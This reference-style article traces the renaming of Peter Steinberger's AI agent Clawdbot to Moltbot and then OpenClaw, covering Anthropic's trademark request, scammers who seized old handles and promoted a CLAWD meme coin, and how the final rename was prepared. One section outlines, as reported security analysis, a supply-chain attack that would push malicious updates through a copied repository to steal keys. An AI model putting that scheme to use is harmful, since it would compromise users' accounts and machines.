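The change also made it easier to confuse the software with the lobster it housed, because "Clawdbot" sounds like a name for the lobster. Anyone who installed the software and called their own agent something else was now running a program named after Steinberger's assistant. The new name also sounded the same as "Claude bot".

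## Anthropic's trademark request and the argument over it

### The emails

Steinberger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that just as Clawdbot was taking off, an Anthropic employee sent him "a very friendly email" saying the company didn't like the name. He credited Anthropic for not sending a lawyer's letter, but understood that he had to change the name quickly.

Steinberger asked for two days to change the name. The project was using it for its Twitter handle, web addresses, npm packages, GitHub account and Docker registry. He needed a new name that was available in all of these places, and good web addresses were expensive. He says he didn't sleep for two nights.

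Then another friendly email arrived, but it said the lawyers were getting uneasy. Steinberger gave up looking for a name he liked and took Moltbot because he had a set of addresses for it. He hasn't said whether Anthropic agreed to the two days.

The project's lore page gives a shorter timeline, in which Anthropic's email arrives at 5am on 27 January and Steinberger settles on the new name at 6:14. That is too short for two sleepless nights, or for the "days" he told Fridman he had spent researching names. Both accounts could be true if the 5am email was the one about the lawyers and the friendly one came around 25 January. The hour is plausible, since 5am in Vienna is 8pm the previous day in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its offices. But the lore page is a comic account and may compress several days into one morning.

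TBPN Digest's *ClawdBot rebrands to MoltBot as Anthropic enforces trademark* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, also reports that the change happened "within hours". It probably looked that way to people who didn't know about the earlier email.

### "Asked", "forced" and "legal threats"

Steinberger has described these emails very differently at different times. On the day of the renaming, the project's X account posted that Anthropic had "asked" for a new name, while he wrote on his own account that Anthropic had "forced" him. Briefly quotes him as saying at about the same time, "They didn't send their lawyers. They sent someone internally." He still gave Anthropic "kudos" when he spoke to Fridman in February.

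Steinberger's tone changed after he joined OpenAI later that month. He joked on X that Anthropic had only sent him "love letters from their legal department", according to OMR's *OpenAI vs. Meta, Anthropic & Europe*. In an April post quoted by Tiny Core Studios (2026), he wrote of the two companies, "One welcomed me, one sent legal threats."

"Asked" and "forced" can both be right, because a lone developer can't safely refuse when a company with a registered trademark and a legal department asks him to change a name quickly. "Legal threats" is harder to support. The closest thing to a threat in Steinberger's detailed accounts is his remark about uneasy lawyers, and he called that email friendly. He may have meant later correspondence, such as the demand for his web addresses, but he hasn't described its wording. He was also annoyed with Anthropic for other reasons in April. The earlier accounts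 are better evidence because they are more detailed and he gave them closer to the event.

The harsher version has spread in the press anyway. The Information wrote that the software became Moltbot and then OpenClaw "after legal threats from Anthropic". The order is correct, but the wording suggests that Anthropic caused both changes, and Steinberger dropped the name Moltbot because he disliked it. Fortune attributed the name changes largely to "politics", which is too vague to identify a cause.

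Anthropic seems to have said little or nothing in public about the request. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that the company wanted to avoid confusion with Claude, which agrees with what Steinberger says. Only the text of the emails could show how threatening they were.

### Clawbot and the old web addresses

The simplest change would have been to drop the "d", since "Clawbot" would have kept the lobster and most of the joke. Steinberger answered this idea with "Not allowed to," which Briefly quotes from Business Insider.

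Trademark lawyer Xavier Morales gives a different account in *Anthropic Forces “Clawdbot” to Rebrand as “Moltbot”*, on his firm's Secure Your Trademark blog. In his version, Steinberger asks whether he can drop the "d" and is told "Not allowed to." Morales seems to have mixed up the speakers, since the words are Steinberger's. Anthropic may have explicitly ruled out Clawbot, or Steinberger may have concluded from the emails that it would. The objection can't have covered every name containing "claw", because he chose OpenClaw three days later and has kept it.

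Anthropic also wanted the old web addresses. In February, after the software had changed its name twice, Steinberger told Fridman that he still had to hand them over and wasn't allowed to keep redirects, which send visitors from an old address to a new one. He expected clawd.bot to show only an error page from the following week.

He worried that people who followed an old link would find nothing there, search for the program and perhaps end up on a copy of the website that served malware. He thought there should be a safer way to do it, though he admitted he hadn't researched trademark law much.

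He has a point. Anthropic had an understandable reason to refuse a redirect, which would have kept the disputed name in use and led people who typed something that sounds like Claude to another developer's product. But once Anthropic owned the address, it could have posted a notice that the software had a new name and didn't come from Anthropic. This would have cleared up more confusion than an error page. Steinberger doesn't mention whether anyone suggested it.

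### How close Clawdbot was to Claude

A trademark is a word, logo or other sign that shows customers who makes a product. Its owner can't control every use of it. In the United States, the owner can stop someone from using a similar name if there is a "likelihood of confusion", meaning that customers might think the same company makes both products or that one company has approved the other's. This can apply even if the newcomer didn't intend to deceive anyone. Courts weigh several factors, and usually give the most weight to how similar the names and the products are.

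Sound was the worst factor for Steinberger, because people pronounce "Clawd" and "Claude" the same way. Secure Your Trademark cites decisions in which the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the US Patent and Trademark Office, found SEYCOS too close to SEIKO for watches, and CRESCO too close to KRESSCO. The Board rules on registration, not infringement, but courts also take sound seriously. Adding "bot" helped very little, since it only describes the product, and people might call a bot made by Anthropic a "Claude bot". The transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast has "ClaudeBot", and Fridman had to explain to his listeners which Claude he meant.

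The names are easier to tell apart in writing, where "Clawdbot" has a "w" and no "e" and usually appears next to a lobster. This helps Steinberger's case only to a limited extent, because courts ask whether someone who came across the names on different occasions, and remembered them imperfectly, might connect them, not whether a customer could tell them apart side by side. Many people also first heard of Clawdbot in videos and podcasts, where the spelling made no difference.

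The names also differ in meaning, since one refers to a claw and the other is a man's first name, but the pun works only if the reader thinks of Claude. A joke can reduce confusion when the trademark's owner would obviously never have made it, as with mockery. Clawdbot, however, was an affectionate pun, and Anthropic had made the same one when it named the Claude Code mascot Clawd. Users who knew the mascot had more reason than others to think that the lobster belonged to Anthropic. The US Supreme Court also held in 2023, in a case about a dog toy that imitated a Jack Daniel's bottle, that a parody gets no special exemption when its maker uses it as a brand.

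The products were closely related. Anthropic's trademark registrations for CLAUDE cover software that uses an AI model for "simulating natural conversation", and Clawdbot was software for talking to an AI model, which could be Claude. In Steinberger's defence, he wasn't selling a rival model, and he gave his program away. But customers can assume a connection between products that don't compete, and an open-source licence doesn't help because it gives people permission to copy the code, not to use another company's name.

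Claude and Clawdbot also shared many users. Programmers who paid for Claude were likely to try Clawdbot, and they heard about both on X and GitHub. Steinberger could have argued that programmers look carefully at what they install, and that the project's GitHub page made clear who was behind it. This was probably his best argument, but it weakened through January as less technical users arrived.

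Courts also look for evidence that customers were actually confused. Fridman said in his introduction that Anthropic made its request because of confusion between the two names, but he gave no example there of a user who had confused them.

Anthropic had the stronger case, mainly because the names sounded alike and the products were closely related. But no court ruled on it, because Steinberger gave way within days, after two emails. He lived in Europe, so a dispute might have involved European or British law, which uses a similar test. In July 2026, Anthropic sued the security company Abnormal AI in a separate dispute.

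Law360's *Anthropic Can't Get 'Claude Mythos' TMs Yet, USPTO Says* reports that the US trademark office applied the same test to Anthropic and initially refused to register "Claude Mythos" for the company's AI products, because it found that people would probably confuse the name with one already registered.

### "There's no trademark for this"

In an episode of the podcast Insecure Agents published three days before the renaming, Steinberger said of the name, "I looked it up. There's no trademark for this," as quoted by Briefly.

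If he meant the exact words "Clawd" or "Clawdbot", he appears to have been right about Anthropic. Neither is in Gleanmark's *ANTHROPIC, PBC*, a list of the company's US trademarks and applications as of April 2026. But the list does include CLAUDE. These are the entries that matter most for the dispute:

| Entry | Covers | Filed | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE (word) | Online AI software | 10 February 2023 | Registered 7 January 2025 |
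| CLAUDE (word) | Downloadable AI software | 20 December 2023 | Registered 23 December 2025 |
| 99551820 (image) | Downloadable coding software | 17 December 2025 | Pending |
| 99554655 (image) | Online coding software | 18 December 2025 | Pending |

Clawdbot was downloadable software, and Anthropic's registration for that category was only twelve days old when Steinberger adopted the name on 4 January. That helps him less than it seems to, because a US registration generally gives its owner priority from the application date, and Anthropic had applied in 2023. Its registration for online software, also filed in 2023, was already a year old.

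Steinberger couldn't have found CLAUDE through an exact-match search for "Clawd", which returns only names that contain those five letters in that order. A trademark lawyer would also look for names that sound alike, likely misspellings, and similar names on related products.

Secure Your Trademark makes the same point. Morales earns his living from such searches, but the advice is standard. He goes too far when he calls "Cloud", "Clod" and "Claw" potential "landmines" for developers. "Cloud" is an everyday word in computing, and Steinberger's final choice, OpenClaw, contains "Claw". Steinberger didn't need a better search to find the older name, because he had already made a pun on it.

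### Did Anthropic own "Clawd"?

Briefly's summary of a Business Insider article states that Anthropic "owns the Clawd trademark", but the statement is outside the passages Briefly quotes from the article. The Gleanmark list has no Clawd word mark, registered or pending.

The claim may come from the two image applications in the table, which Gleanmark identifies only by number because they contain no words. They cover software for writing, testing and explaining computer code, which sounds much more like Claude Code than like Claude in general. Anthropic claims in both applications that it first used the image on 20 June 2024 and first used it in commerce on 29 September 2025, according to Trademarkdir's *Serial #99551820 Trademark*, which reproduces the application for downloadable software, and its *Serial #99554655 Trademark*.

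Both dates point to the Claude Code mascot. Business Insider wrote that Clawd, "the official logo of Claude Code", dates from June 2024. Anthropic didn't release Claude Code to the public until 2025, so the reporter may well have taken the earlier date from the applications and seen the image there. Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code on the later date.

Anthropic also applied to protect the online-software image in Britain. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/002* (2026) published the image on 9 January with a reference to application 99554655, but with no name or description. The image is very probably the mascot, though the written records alone don't prove it.

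An application to protect a picture gives Anthropic no exclusive right to the word "Clawd". US law protects some names that companies use without registering, but to rely on this, Anthropic would have had to show that customers already knew the mascot's name and connected it with the company. It didn't need to, because it already had the CLAUDE trademark. Steinberger wrote in his 30 January announcement that Anthropic's legal team had asked him to reconsider "Clawd". Anthropic objected to that word but did not necessarily own it as a trademark.

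Anthropic's December filings were probably not preparation for a fight with Steinberger, whose software was still called Clawdis in mid-December and was almost unknown. Anthropic had recently started using the image in a product and would have wanted to protect it anyway. Neither application had led to a registration by the time of the dispute. The US office published the one for downloadable software on 19 May 2026 so that others could object to it. An examiner had sent Anthropic a preliminary list of problems with the online one on 23 April.

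### Did Anthropic have to act?

Anthropic's defenders argue that it had no choice. If a company lets others use names like its own, its name gradually stops identifying it alone, and the next imitator can cite the earlier ones. An owner who waits too long can also lose the right to object. By the time of the renaming, Clawdbot had more than 60,000 GitHub stars, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed later that it hadn't noticed. It also doesn't seem to have singled Steinberger out. Gleanmark lists eight cases involving Anthropic before the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, all brought by Anthropic.

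Still, "no choice" is too strong. A company doesn't lose a trademark by tolerating one pun, and it can give written permission to use a name. Secure Your Trademark mentions agreements that let two similar names coexist, although Morales thinks Steinberger would have needed his own trademark to negotiate such an agreement.

Anthropic had a good reason, largely unrelated to trademark theory, not to offer such permission. If an agent called Clawdbot had deleted someone's files or leaked their messages, many people would have blamed Anthropic. Clawdbot could run any command on its user's computer, and nobody had solved prompt injection. Steinberger himself said the software was "all vibe-coded", meaning AI had written it without close human review, and doubted that any company would touch it.

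The critics were more concerned with goodwill. The blog CTO4AI acknowledged that Anthropic had avoided the mistake of sending a lawyer's letter, but said it had still managed to "deeply alienate" a man who had named his project after its model. According to Secure Your Trademark, other developers saw the request as overreach because Clawdbot used Claude legitimately and made it more useful. Morales also quotes DHH, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, calling Anthropic's recent moves "customer hostile". That remark seems to concern Anthropic's decision on 9 January to block outside tools from posing as Claude Code, so it isn't good evidence of DHH's view on the name.

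The critics also had a commercial argument, that Clawdbot gave people a reason to subscribe to Claude. It did, but those subscribers could be expensive for Anthropic, because a subscription has a fixed monthly price and an agent can work through the night, retrying tasks and calling other tools. OMR mentions speculation that Anthropic was worried about the cost of users who ran their agents on its "Max" plan. This may be true, but it doesn't explain the trademark request, since renaming an agent doesn't reduce the computing power it uses.

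In April, Anthropic separately stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions, so users had to pay for usage through its API, the interface that lets other programs use Claude. Steinberger objected to this too. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic briefly suspended OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger's account for suspicious activity* (2026), he found the timing suspicious because Anthropic had recently added similar features to Cowork, its own agent.

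Anthropic was entitled to ask for a new name, and asking was probably sensible. The terms are harder to defend. The project had already used the name for three weeks, so a few more days would have done Anthropic little harm, and would have given Steinberger time to plan the change.

### Did the dispute send Steinberger to OpenAI?

Steinberger's move to OpenAI became public on 15 February, nineteen days after the project became Moltbot. Many people saw an obvious connection between the two events. Gadget Review wrote that Anthropic had chosen "legal enforcement over partnership", and quoted a podcast that said Anthropic had "fumbled" the most viral agent project to OpenAI.

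The best evidence for this view is the remark about "legal threats", because he was answering a follower who asked why he went to OpenAI instead of Anthropic. But he wrote it two months after the decision, as an OpenAI employee, and during another quarrel with Anthropic, which had just suspended his Claude account for suspicious activity and restored it only after he complained on X. A one-line reply written in those circumstances shows that he resented the emails, but not that they were the reason he chose OpenAI.

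It isn't clear that Anthropic offered Steinberger a job. The joke about love letters suggests that it never did. A commenter on the blog post *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* (2026) recalled that he had once turned down a job at Anthropic, but gave no source. If Anthropic made no offer in February, he can't have rejected one because of the dispute, though the dispute may have kept the two sides from talking.

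Steinberger had also been moving towards OpenAI's tools for months, and he wrote most of the project with Codex. Willison's blog post of 14 October 2025 about Steinberger's working methods was tagged with both Codex and Claude Code. Steinberger told Fridman that he had repeatedly failed to get an AI to rewrite part of VibeTunnel in a programming language that used less memory. Four or five months later he gave the job to Codex, which worked for about six hours and got almost everything right. His preference for Codex is older than the emails, so they can't have caused it. But liking a company's tool is different from wanting to work there, and he was still naming things after Claude while he used Codex.

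The dispute also doesn't explain why Steinberger turned down Meta. Meta had no part in the argument over the name, so any grudge against Anthropic gave him no reason to prefer OpenAI to Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, phoned him, and Steinberger was impressed that Zuckerberg still wrote code. "He gets me," Steinberger said. Heath, citing unnamed sources in *How did Meta lose the ClawFather*, reports that Meta offered more money but that OpenAI's vision suited Steinberger better. Having sold his first company, he could afford to take the smaller offer.

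In the announcement quoted in *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI*, Steinberger wrote that he wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use". He needed the latest models and research to do this, and he didn't want to build a large company. These are good reasons for joining a big AI company, but they don't explain as well why he chose OpenAI, though he did add that it was "the fastest way to bring this to everyone". In a March interview with Heath (2026), *OpenClaw's creator on joining OpenAI and what's next*, Steinberger said he hadn't planned to work at any company, and he didn't address why he had picked OpenAI over Meta.

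The dispute probably mattered less to Steinberger's decision to join OpenAI than people commonly claim. It made Anthropic less attractive to him, and it indirectly gave him a reason to phone Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the name OpenClaw. He might well have joined OpenAI without the dispute.

### The foundation

OpenAI hired Steinberger but did not turn OpenClaw into one of its products. Altman wrote that the software would "live in a foundation as an open source project" and that OpenAI would continue to support it, and OpenClaw's press page describes the same arrangement. Before he joined, Steinberger had preferred a foundation or nonprofit to a large acquisition, according to Briefly's summary of an interview from the time of the first renaming.

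OMR says that OpenAI funds the foundation, which is more specific than Altman's promise of support. This raises the worry that OpenClaw would come to favour OpenAI's models. Gadget Review reported that it was already "optimizing for GPT models instead of Claude". Steinberger insisted to Heath that the project would be "little Switzerland", neutral between the companies. In April, he said he still used Claude, but only to test that OpenClaw worked with it.

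## The change to Moltbot and the loss of the old accounts

### Choosing the name

Steinberger has given two explanations for the name Moltbot. In his OpenClaw announcement of 30 January, he wrote that it came from "a chaotic 5am Discord brainstorm with the community". Two weeks later, he told Fridman that he chose it because he had a set of web addresses for it.

The fullest description of the brainstorm is on the project's lore page, in the version from the Moltbot documentation. People proposed hundreds of names, including Shelldon, Pinchy, Thermidor, Crusty, Lobstar, Nacre and Scuttlebot, and "Moltbot won". If, according to the page, the session began at 5am and Steinberger decided by 6:14, they had at most 74 minutes to choose.

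Both explanations can be true. A crowd can invent hundreds of names in an hour, far more than anyone could check and buy a full set of addresses for. Steinberger had already spent days researching names, and he told Fridman he thought he had "reserved the important things". He therefore probably had the addresses for Moltbot before the session, and either suggested the name himself or recognised it when somebody else did. It's also possible that someone proposed it at 5am and he bought the addresses then, which takes only minutes. But he described Moltbot as the set he "had", which sounds more like he had reserved it earlier.

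It's less clear that there was a vote. It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?* describes a "community voting session", but it also quotes the lore page's wording about Anthropic's polite email, so the reporter may have inferred the vote from the word "won". The lore page gives no count, and its account of Steinberger's decision begins with "fuck it", which sounds more like he was tired and ending a discussion than announcing a result.

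The name Moltbot refers to molting. A lobster has to shed its shell to grow, and the project was growing very fast. Business Today's *Why viral AI assistant Clawdbot was forced to become Moltbot* (2026) quotes Steinberger's slogan for the change, "New shell, same lobster soul". Barnes's *Clawdbot Rebrands to Moltbot After Trademark Request From Anthropic* calls the new name "more defensible" than the old one, which is fair, since it doesn't sound like "Claude".

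As a product name, though, "Moltbot" had the weakness of making sense only to people who knew that a lobster called Clawd had just had to change its name. Anyone who first heard of the software a month later would have recognized the reference to shedding skin but not the reason for it.

### The altered lore page

OpenClaw's current lore page instead says that "OpenClaw won" the session of 27 January "because molting is what lobsters do to grow", a reason that fits only the name Moltbot.

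An earlier copy of the page, in a mirror of OpenClaw's repository, shows how the mistake arose. The mirror dates the file to 03:16 Central European Time on 30 January, one minute after the new name appeared in the README. In this copy the lobster is "living in a OpenClaw", with the wrong article, and the explanation of the name reads "OpenClaw = MOLT + BOT". Someone, or more likely a coding agent, had replaced the old name throughout the file without regard to what the sentences meant.

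When later editors corrected the article, they changed the formula to "OPEN + CLAW" and added an account of the second renaming, but they missed the line about the vote. As a result, the page now describes Moltbot as the name between Clawdbot and OpenClaw, but a few lines later it states that OpenClaw won the vote on the day the software became Moltbot. It also describes scammers posing as "Head of Engineering at OpenClaw" on 27 January, when they were actually using the name Clawdbot.

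The change to Moltbot probably damaged the page in the same way as the change to Clawdbot had. A copy of an older text on another site has the formula "Moltbot = CLAW + TARDIS" and the claim that "everyone liked Moltbot more" than an earlier name. That sentence was originally about Clawdis or Clawdbot. The site may have replaced the name itself, but the replacement looks just like those in the project's own files.

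The damage mostly affects names. The seven rejected proposals, the two clock times and the order of events are the same in the Moltbot version and the current one.

### Three services in one morning

By late January, cryptocurrency traders were following Steinberger closely. They had also made tokens based on his earlier project VibeTunnel, but on a smaller scale. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that someone now came into the project's Discord server about every half hour to post about a token, although the server's rules banned talk of finance. His X notifications were so full of these messages that he could hardly find any about the software. He knew the traders were a nuisance but hadn't realised they were also good with scripts.

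He started with X. Only one account can hold a handle at a time, so he planned to rename the project's main account to @moltbot and then immediately rename an empty account to @clawdbot, so that nobody else could take the old handle. He opened the two accounts in separate browser windows and submitted one change after the other. That took about five seconds, and by then someone else had taken @clawdbot.

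Steinberger then moved on to GitHub in a panic. He meant to rename the project's organization, a shared account that held the code, but renamed his personal account, steipete, instead. He told Fridman that GitHub's renaming page is slightly confusing and that he took about 30 seconds to notice the mistake. By then someone else had registered steipete.

Steinberger had reserved an npm account for the new name but not the main package, which users would install. Uploading the package took about a minute, and someone else published one under that name first.

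Steinberger gave these estimates, in seconds, two weeks later. The Moltbot version of the lore page roughly matches them, giving "within SECONDS" for X and "within minutes" for GitHub. If his figures are right, the three gaps total just over a minute and a half.

*Clawdbot’s rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, reports that the project's GitHub organization briefly changed hands. But Steinberger wrote on the day of the loss that the mistake "only affected my personal account, not the org". He is quoted in *Moltbot founder denies involvement in meme coins after scammers exploit Clawdbot rebrand*, a news report that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished. The organization held the source code, so if he was right, the thieves could impersonate him but couldn't change the program that people downloaded from the project's own page.

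### Why the names were so easy to take

When an account on X or GitHub gave up a name, anyone could take it immediately, and the previous owner had no priority. Steinberger complained to Fridman that none of the services had "squatter protection". Even an hour's delay, during which only the old owner could reclaim the name, would have saved both accounts.

On npm, Steinberger lost a new name rather than an old one. Nobody had registered the package, so it went to whoever uploaded first. By then the project's X account was called @moltbot, and anyone watching it could guess which package name he would need next.

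This is why the renaming had to be "atomic", as Fridman put it. Programmers use the word for a group of changes that either all happen together or don't happen at all. In a bank transfer, for example, the money must leave one account and reach the other, with no moment in between when someone else could take it. Steinberger couldn't change the names this way across three services run by separate teams. He couldn't even do it within X, because an ordinary user can't swap the names of two accounts in one step. The people watching him could also tell from each change what he was about to do.

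Steinberger could have avoided some of the losses. A small placeholder package on npm would have reserved the name, although publishing it early might have revealed it. He could also have kept the old X account and posted a notice there pointing to a new one, but the new account would have started with no followers. The GitHub mistake was a slip of the kind exhausted people make.

### The CLAWD token

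The new owner of @clawdbot immediately posted a cryptocurrency wallet address, according to the lore page. Steinberger told Fridman that the account promoted new tokens, and that both it and the captured GitHub account served malware. He didn't describe the malware or mention any victims, so it's hard to say how much harm it did. There is much more evidence about the tokens.

A meme coin is a cryptocurrency that people buy because it is getting attention, and it usually has no product behind it. Anyone can create one in minutes on a site such as pump.fun. The best-known CLAWD token came from that site, and its only connection to the software was its name.

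Several sources say the CLAWD token launched during or just after the renaming. Binns writes that scammers launched it while the name was changing, and PCrisk's *How to avoid getting scammed by fake "Clawdbot ($CLAWD)" websites* says criminals began promoting it hours afterwards. But MEXC's *Moltbot Founder Warns of Fake CLAWD Meme Coin Scams*, republished from CryptoPotato, cites a researcher who was already warning on 25 January that CLAWD was unofficial and that Steinberger had denied involvement. At least one CLAWD token was therefore trading two days before he lost the accounts. Others with the same name may have followed on the 27th, which would explain the later dates.

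The earlier date also helps explain why someone had a script ready. People who already held CLAWD could expect to make money if an official-looking account recommended it, and @clawdbot was the best account for this.

The token's market value reportedly peaked at about $16 million. MEXC's *Fake ‘ClawdBot’ AI Token Hits $16M Before 90% Crash* adds that it fell from roughly $8 million to under $800,000 as soon as Steinberger publicly denied any involvement. The headline's 90% refers to that fall. The loss from the peak was about 95%, and half of the peak value had gone before the denial that supposedly caused the crash. Steinberger had also denied involvement by 25 January, so some people must already have known his position when he repeated it on the 27th. The later denial probably reached many more people, because the cryptocurrency press was by then covering him over the renaming.

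These figures don't show how much money people lost. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins. If there are a billion coins and someone pays 1.6 cents for one, the total is $16 million, even if buyers have spent only a small part of that. Another report gave a value of $8.48 million and a trading volume of more than $17 million, but volume counts the same coin again each time someone resells it. Binns's statement that scammers "banked millions" may be right, but a peak market value doesn't prove it. People who bought near the peak and didn't sell in time lost nearly everything they put in.

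By his own account, Steinberger made no money from the token, though he could have. Traders kept urging him to support the project by "claiming the fees", a share of the trading income from tokens in his name. He refused, partly because he was already well off and partly because he didn't want to encourage them. Accepting would also have made it much harder to deny that the token was his. Earlier in January, a token called RALPH had fallen by about 80% after a wallet linked to the developer sold roughly $300,000 worth. Like Steinberger, that developer said he hadn't agreed to the token's creation.

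Steinberger wrote on X on the 27th that he would "never do a coin". He told Okoth (2026), in *ClawdBot Creator Disowns Crypto After Scammers Hijack AI Project Rebrand*, that these people were making his online life "a living hell". When Okoth asked whether Steinberger's earlier joke about a "vibecoin" had encouraged them, Steinberger said he doubted that many of them had understood the pun.

The scams extended beyond the token, and people who had never bought it could also lose money. Some scammers posed on GitHub as senior Clawdbot engineers to promote other coins. PCrisk describes fake CLAWD websites that asked visitors for the login details of their cryptocurrency wallets, and others that used "drainers", programs that empty a wallet once its owner connects it.

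### The lookalike sites

On 29 January, Stefan Dasic of Malwarebytes described an operation that seemed more patient. He had found three web addresses that imitated the project's names: "moltbot" and "clawdbot" with the ending .you, and "clawbot" with the ending .ai. He also found a copy of the project's source code on GitHub, named clawbot, in an account called gstarwd. Steinberger had said he wasn't allowed to use the spelling "clawbot", which anyone who had only heard the name could easily type.

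The website looked professional, with tutorials, download buttons and the information that helps a page rank well in search engines. Hidden data in the page listed Steinberger as its author and linked to his real profiles. The site advertised more than 61,500 GitHub stars, which belonged to the genuine project, and warned visitors about fake cryptocurrency tokens. Some of its links led to the real documentation, but "View on GitHub" led to the copy.

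Dasic then read the copied code and found nothing wrong with it. It contained no malware and worked the same way as the original. In his view that was the point, because he thought someone was preparing a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software before it reaches its users. It would go roughly like this:

1. Someone searches for the software, finds the copy and installs it. A security check at this stage would find no problem.
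2. The user gives the program access to chat accounts and adds the keys for paid AI services.
3. Months later, perhaps, the owner of the copy adds malicious code.
4. The user runs a routine update. A program installed from source usually fetches updates from the place it came from, so the malicious code arrives without another decision by the user.

The attacker could then read the user's conversations, steal the keys and run commands on the computer.

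The plan is plausible, but Dasic inferred it. He had found no attack by the time he wrote, and clean code isn't by itself evidence of a future one, since legitimate copies are also clean. Someone who only wanted to sell visitors something or show them advertisements might have built nearly the same site. The false authorship and the link to the copy are stronger evidence, because they show that the owner meant to deceive people about where the software came from. Malwarebytes also sells protection against such sites, which gives it a reason to present them as dangerous.

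The renaming may also not have set all of this off. Two of the three addresses imitate the old name, and Malwarebytes gives no registration dates, so they could be older than 27 January. The renaming did make the addresses more useful to an impostor, because for several days people had good reason to expect the project under an unfamiliar name and address, while its former official X account was being used to spread false information.

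### Getting the accounts back

Steinberger recovered his GitHub name on the same day. He told Fridman that people he knew at GitHub and at X "moved heaven and earth" for him, and according to the lore page, someone contacted a senior vice-president at GitHub. The recovery took a few hours because GitHub's staff ran into bugs in their own system while they tried to reverse the change. The news service PANews reported the fix at 19:08 on 27 January, in a notice that MEXC republished as *ClawdBot founder* (2026). The notice doesn't give a time zone, but 19:08 in China would be just after noon in Vienna, which would fit a recovery time of a few hours.

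X took about a day longer. In the meantime, Steinberger told people that the official account was @moltbot and "not any of the 20 scam variations of it". Briefly's summary of the Business Insider report must be mistaken in saying that the thieves took the Moltbot handle, since Steinberger was directing people to @moltbot that day. X apparently removed the stolen @clawdbot account before its staff set up forwarding to the new one.

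Steinberger found npm the hardest of the three because a different team ran it. He didn't tell Fridman whether he got the package name back.

Steinberger had a large following and could contact people inside the companies directly. Most developers would have had to fill in a support form and wait, so the recovery is weak evidence of how well these services protect ordinary users.

Existing users had little to do. Steinberger assured them that the next update would work as before, and Business Today reported on 28 January that he had renamed the code repositories and was replacing clawd.bot with molt.bot. The renaming was still incomplete. ClawdHub, the project's directory of add-ons, had its old name when he went to sleep. According to the lore page, Molty would "soon" move from a folder called `clawd` to one called `molt`, and that statement was still there on 30 January, after the software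 had become OpenClaw.

Steinberger joked in public about the chaos that day. According to the lore page, he remarked that "this is cinema". But he told Fridman that he had been exhausted, close to crying and stuck with a name he didn't like, and that people who claimed to be helping him were making him miserable. He remembered thinking, "I did show you the future, you build it," and came very close to deleting the project.

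Steinberger is the only source for this, but his account is believable, and he could have felt both ways. Deleting the project wouldn't have ended the software, because its licence let anyone with a copy continue it. But it would have removed the one version that people could trust and left them to choose among the copies, including the one Malwarebytes was about to find. He said he kept the project because contributors had put time into it and had plans for it, and he felt deleting it wouldn't be right.

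## The change to OpenClaw and how it was prepared

### A name he couldn't live with

Steinberger renamed the software a second time because he disliked the name Moltbot. In the OpenClaw announcement of 30 January, he wrote that the name was meaningful but "never quite rolled off the tongue". He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he woke up after the first renaming, made a beta version under the name Moltbot and "couldn't live with" it. Security researchers were flooding him with emails at the time, and he felt the name should have been the least of his worries. He has made the same complaint about "Clawdis" and "PSPDF", which makes this reason believable.

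Like Fridman and The Information, *Agentic AI Security*, a guide from the security company Tenable, wrongly credits Anthropic with this change too, blaming "a trademark dispute with Anthropic" for both new names. The mistake is easy to make because the two changes came within three days, and a writer who covers both in one sentence will tend to give them one cause. Padmanabhan (2026), in *The lobster sheds its shell for the third time*, was more careful and referred only to "earlier" trademark concerns.

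Steinberger explained the change differently at the time. According to ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents*, he told the technology site TechCrunch that the decision was proactive, and that he had hired someone to research trademarks and had OpenAI's permission. He probably said this in a TechCrunch article with a very similar headline, which OpenClaw's press page dates to 30 January. He gave Fridman a consistent account two weeks later, and there is no sign that Anthropic objected to "Moltbot", which sounds nothing like "Claude".

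Anthropic's request still led indirectly to the change. Without it, Steinberger wouldn't have had to choose a name in a hurry, and the software might have stayed Clawdbot.

### What "Open" and "Claw" stood for

In the announcement, Steinberger explained that "Open" meant open source, open to everyone and community-driven, while "Claw" was "our lobster heritage, a nod to where we came from". The new name kept the reference to lobsters but dropped the one to molting, so newcomers could understand it without knowing about the first renaming. It also dropped "bot", which Moltbot had kept from the web address that gave Clawdbot its name.

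"Claw" is also "Clawd," the earlier pun on Claude, without the "d." It no longer sounds the same as Anthropic's trademark, although it still starts the same way.

The "Open" in the new name created a different risk. Many open-source programs use that prefix, but so does OpenAI, which also makes AI agents. After a dispute with one AI company, Steinberger could have ended up in another with OpenAI.

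### Preparing in secret

Steinberger thought of "OpenClaw" after sleeping on the problem once more. He had nearly settled on another name before that, but he wouldn't tell Fridman what it was, even in February, because traders would probably make a token out of it.

This time Steinberger had someone else check OpenClaw for trademarks instead of looking the name up himself. He wrote in the announcement that the searches "came back clear". A clear search lowers the risk of a dispute, but a company with a similar name could still object.

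Steinberger phoned Sam Altman to ask whether the name OpenClaw was acceptable. Speaking to Fridman, he described the call as "Please tell me this is fine". He doubted that OpenAI could claim the name, but asking "felt like the right thing to do". He didn't repeat Altman's answer on the podcast. The clearest evidence of it is an ARY News report that OpenAI gave permission. He mentioned no similar call to Anthropic about "Claw", although Anthropic had just objected to "Clawd".

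The web addresses cost Steinberger "quite a bit of money", and he still didn't get the .com address. A few contributors helped him list every account name they needed to register before anyone else could. For the first renaming, he had relied on a mental list and overlooked the main npm package.

Only this small group knew the name, whereas on 27 January people had proposed names in the project's Discord, where anyone could read them. Steinberger kept reloading Twitter to see whether anybody had mentioned OpenClaw. He also created several decoy names, presumably hoping that anyone watching him would register those instead, though he didn't explain how he used them. Although the name was supposed to stand for openness, he had good reason to choose it in private after losing an account in five seconds.

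The handle @openclaw needed a different approach because somebody had already registered it, though the account had been inactive since 2016. Steinberger paid about $10,000 for a business account on X, which let him claim the handle, and he found X's staff very supportive. The old registration probably helped him, since a script can only grab a free name and only X could reassign one that was taken.

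Steinberger had less luck with GitHub. He asked its staff to make the change atomically, but felt he had used up his goodwill there after the first renaming. They didn't do it, so he decided to change the name on GitHub first.

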